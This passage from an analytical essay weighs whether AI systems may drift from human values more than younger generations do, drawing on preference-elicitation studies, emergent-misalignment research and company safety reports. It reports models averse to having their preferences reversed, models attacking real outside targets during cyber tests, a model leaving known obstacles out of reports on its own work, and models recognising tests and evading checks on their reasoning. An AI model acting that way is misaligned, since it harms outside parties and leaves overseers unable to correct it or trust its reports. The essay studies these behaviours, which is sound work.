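Grilo answered that few people try to get so much power, because extra money matters less the more of it you have. He argued that someone who received $10 million could make her family happy by investing it safely, and would have little reason to risk it for $10 trillion. He also thought that rulers enjoy praise, which gives them a reason to keep people alive. Barnett replied that many people want wealth and power. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without others' broad consent, provided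 they could get it and spend it.

Dictatorships provide a little evidence on a smaller scale. Stalin and Pol Pot had nearly total control of their countries, and each caused the deaths of more than a million of the people he ruled. Neither tried to kill everybody. This supports Barnett's view that some people would dominate others if they could, and Cohen and Hutter's view that hardly anyone wants extinction. But the sample is small and unrepresentative, since men who fight their way to the top of a dictatorship are not typical humans.

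It also matters which people the AI copies. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected in the same discussion that some people, including certain radical environmentalists, do want humanity to disappear, and that an AI could imitate them.

Cohen and Hutter spend most of their paper on subtler objections. One is that "do this as well as possible" is a simpler pattern to learn than "do this as a human would", so an imitator might slip from the second to the first and seize power to make sure it succeeds. They answer that nobody in the training data takes over the world to finish a task, so a good predictor could easily tell the two patterns apart. Another objection is that an AI asked to continue a story about a machine conquering the world might act out the plot. They reply that a human author doesn't know how to conquer the world, so a faithful copy of the author's next page wouldn't contain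 a working plan.

These answers are fairly convincing for a system that only imitates. But the leading language models do more than imitate, as Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Developers start with a model that predicts text and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. They subtract a penalty from the reward when the model departs from what the original predictor would have done. Cohen and colleagues argue that developers cannot rely on this penalty to restrain a very capable agent.

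One reason may be that the penalty grows slowly as an action becomes less likely. If the predictor would take some action with probability *p*, a model that always takes it incurs a penalty proportional to ln(1/*p*). That is 6.9 units for something the predictor would do once in a thousand cases, and 13.8 for something it would do once in a million. The second action is a thousand times rarer, but its penalty is only twice as large, so a big enough reward can outweigh it. People occasionally commit fraud and start coups, so a predictor that has learned from human history will give such acts a probability above zero.

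### How far human generations drift

The best-known evidence on generational change comes from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who studied six western European countries in 1970. Interviewers asked people to pick the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. Inglehart called those who picked order and prices materialists, and those who picked a say in government and free speech postmaterialists.

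Materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than ten to one among people over 65, but the two groups were about equal among the youngest adults. Inglehart thought people care most about what was scarce when they were growing up, and the young had grown up in peace and plenty. If he was right, the gap would not close as they aged, and over the next 35 years it mostly didn't. Later surveys found large gaps between generations in countries that had grown rich quickly and small ones where incomes had hardly risen, which fits Hanson's claim that values follow the economy.

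The gap between ten to one and one to one reflects which goals each generation put first. Nearly everyone in 1970 presumably wanted order, stable prices, free speech and a say in government. The World Values Survey also asks whether stealing property or using violence against other people is ever justifiable. In most countries, most people of every age answer "never" or something close to it. This agreement partly explains why people expect human descendants to share more of their values than AI systems would.

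But fifty years is a short time. Over many centuries people have changed their minds about slavery, human sacrifice and leaving the old to die, so even the deepest prohibitions can change. Hanson's argument depends on whether values could change that much within one lifetime.

Human values can change in two ways, and both make it hard for the young to become completely alien to old people who are still alive. Values can change as new generations replace old ones, which was mostly the case in Inglehart's studies, but this can't happen 50 times faster because it takes nearly 20 years to raise a person. Adults can also change their minds, which can happen quickly, but then many old people change theirs too. Gallup found that American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to about 70% in the early 2020s, much too fast for births and deaths to explain. According to the Pew Research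 Center, support among Americans born between 1928 and 1945 rose from 21% in 2001 to 45% in 2019. Support still rose more among the young, and the Red Guards show that a radical minority can grow far apart from its elders in a few months. But speeding up the economy fiftyfold would probably not make human generations 50 times as different from each other.

Neither limit applies to AI systems. A company can train a new model in months, with whatever values the training happens to produce, and the model doesn't have to grow up among people who hold the old values. Much of the economic speed Hanson expects would also presumably come from AI. If so, a future with only human descendants could not move that fast, and comparing AI with human descendants partly means comparing a fast world with a much slower one.

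### What current models choose and do

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. Each model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers presented the pairs in both orders. They then looked for scores that would explain the choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average score *μ* and a variance *σ*², and a model picks *x* over *y* with probability

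Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)),

where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks the higher-scoring outcome 84% of the time.

If a model answered haphazardly, no set of scores would fit its answers. The scores fitted better as models became more capable, and the largest models chose *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*, but *z* over *x*, in fewer than 1% of the triples that the researchers sampled. The models therefore had preferences in this limited sense.

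Some of these preferences are reassuring. The more capable models tended to reject outcomes in which an AI gains power through physical force, although a few did not. Other preferences are disturbing. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, chose as if one Japanese life were worth about ten American lives. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

A large exchange rate, such as the ten-to-one figure, can mean that a model strongly favours one country, or only that the number of lives has little effect on its scores. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the score for saving *N* lives is *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e* raised to the power (gap in *b*)/*a*. With a gap of 2.3, an *a* of 1 gives ten to one, but an *a* of 0.5 gives almost a hundred to one. People are often insensitive to numbers too. In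 a well-known American study from the early 1990s, people offered about $80 on average to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds and about $88 to save 200,000, so the same formula would give some absurd exchange rates for them as well.

Mazeika and colleagues also added outcomes in which a model's own preferences were later reversed. More capable models disliked these outcomes more, especially when the reversed preference was strong, though the researchers did not find models actively resisting change. People share this aversion. A woman of 30 would also refuse to have her deepest convictions reversed overnight. But nobody's safety depends on being able to retrain her, whereas people do rely on being able to retrain an AI that turns out badly, so an AI that resembled us less in this respect would be safer.

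The more capable models also had more similar preferences, even when they came from different companies. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. People within a human generation hold many different opinions, so when some want to harm the old, others will usually object. A set of AI systems with nearly the same preferences might include none that would object.

All this work used models from 2024 or earlier, and later experiments suggest that a model's preferences can change abruptly. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to say that AI should enslave humans, and it advised someone tired of her husband to consider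 hiring a killer. It gave such answers to 20% of a selected set of harmless questions, while the original model never did. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intention behind the code matters more than the code itself. This gives Hanson's view some support, because a model that responds differently to a teacher and a saboteur seems to have learned a very human distinction. But a person who spends a month writing careless code for a bad employer doesn't start praising the Nazis. Human character is much harder to overturn, and Inglehart's cohorts kept their priorities for decades.

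*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that specialists surveyed before this result was known failed to predict it. The paper finds that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. However, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour varies a lot between questions, and that a model's internal activity before the extra training partly predicts which questions will draw bad answers. Betley and colleagues describe the misbehaviour as scattered and without a goal, which is different from a plan to take power.

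Companies test what their models do as well as what they say. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores to date on an audit of thousands of simulated situations, and that it was much less likely than other recent models to overstep its instructions or do things that are hard to undo. But the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on its safety tests, says that without the safeguards it has in normal use, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. An AI can harm people by obeying someone malicious as well as by having aims of its own.

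Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" until recently. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to incidents in cybersecurity tests in which the company's models attacked real outside targets. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that these incidents were best understood as the result of badly configured tests, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but it later retreated from that letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter article *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Both explanations could be partly right, since a badly configured test can give a model the opportunity to attack outside targets, but something in the model must still lead it to do so.

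OpenAI found a smaller problem in GPT-6.2 Astra. The model did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work, according to OpenAI statements that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This resembles a junior employee hiding problems from her manager. An AI that breaks out of its assigned task to attack strangers has no such familiar counterpart among young workers.

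### Comparing a survey with a safety test

We can't tell from the results above whether AI systems differ more from a person of 80 than her grandchildren do, because the researchers asked people and models different questions. Mazeika and colleagues did compare models with politicians, but they used a language model to play the politicians. Someone could give the same 500 choices to real people aged 20 and 80, and check whether their answers differ from each other more or less than they differ from a model's.

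Even a comparison of survey answers could mislead, because researchers write surveys about matters on which humans disagree. They don't ask young people whether they want to keep oxygen in the atmosphere, since everyone would say yes. A model could match the average 20-year-old on every question in the World Values Survey and still differ from all humans on something no one had thought to ask about.

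A model's answers may also reveal more about its training than about what it would do. Its training text includes a great deal about which opinions people approve of, and developers have rewarded it for acceptable answers. Young people learn to please interviewers too, but their friends and employers see how they behave the rest of the time. Developers try to observe models in the same way by simulating real situations, but this works less well if a model can tell that it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading checks on its written reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limits of its assessment that the company's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

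Researchers can also compare what a human generation said when it had little power with what it did once it had a great deal. The young Europeans who answered Inglehart's questions in 1970 went on to run their countries' companies and governments, and they kept paying their parents' pensions. AI systems have so far answered questions and taken tests only while people could still switch them off, so Barnett's objection to the record of human restraint applies to their record as well.
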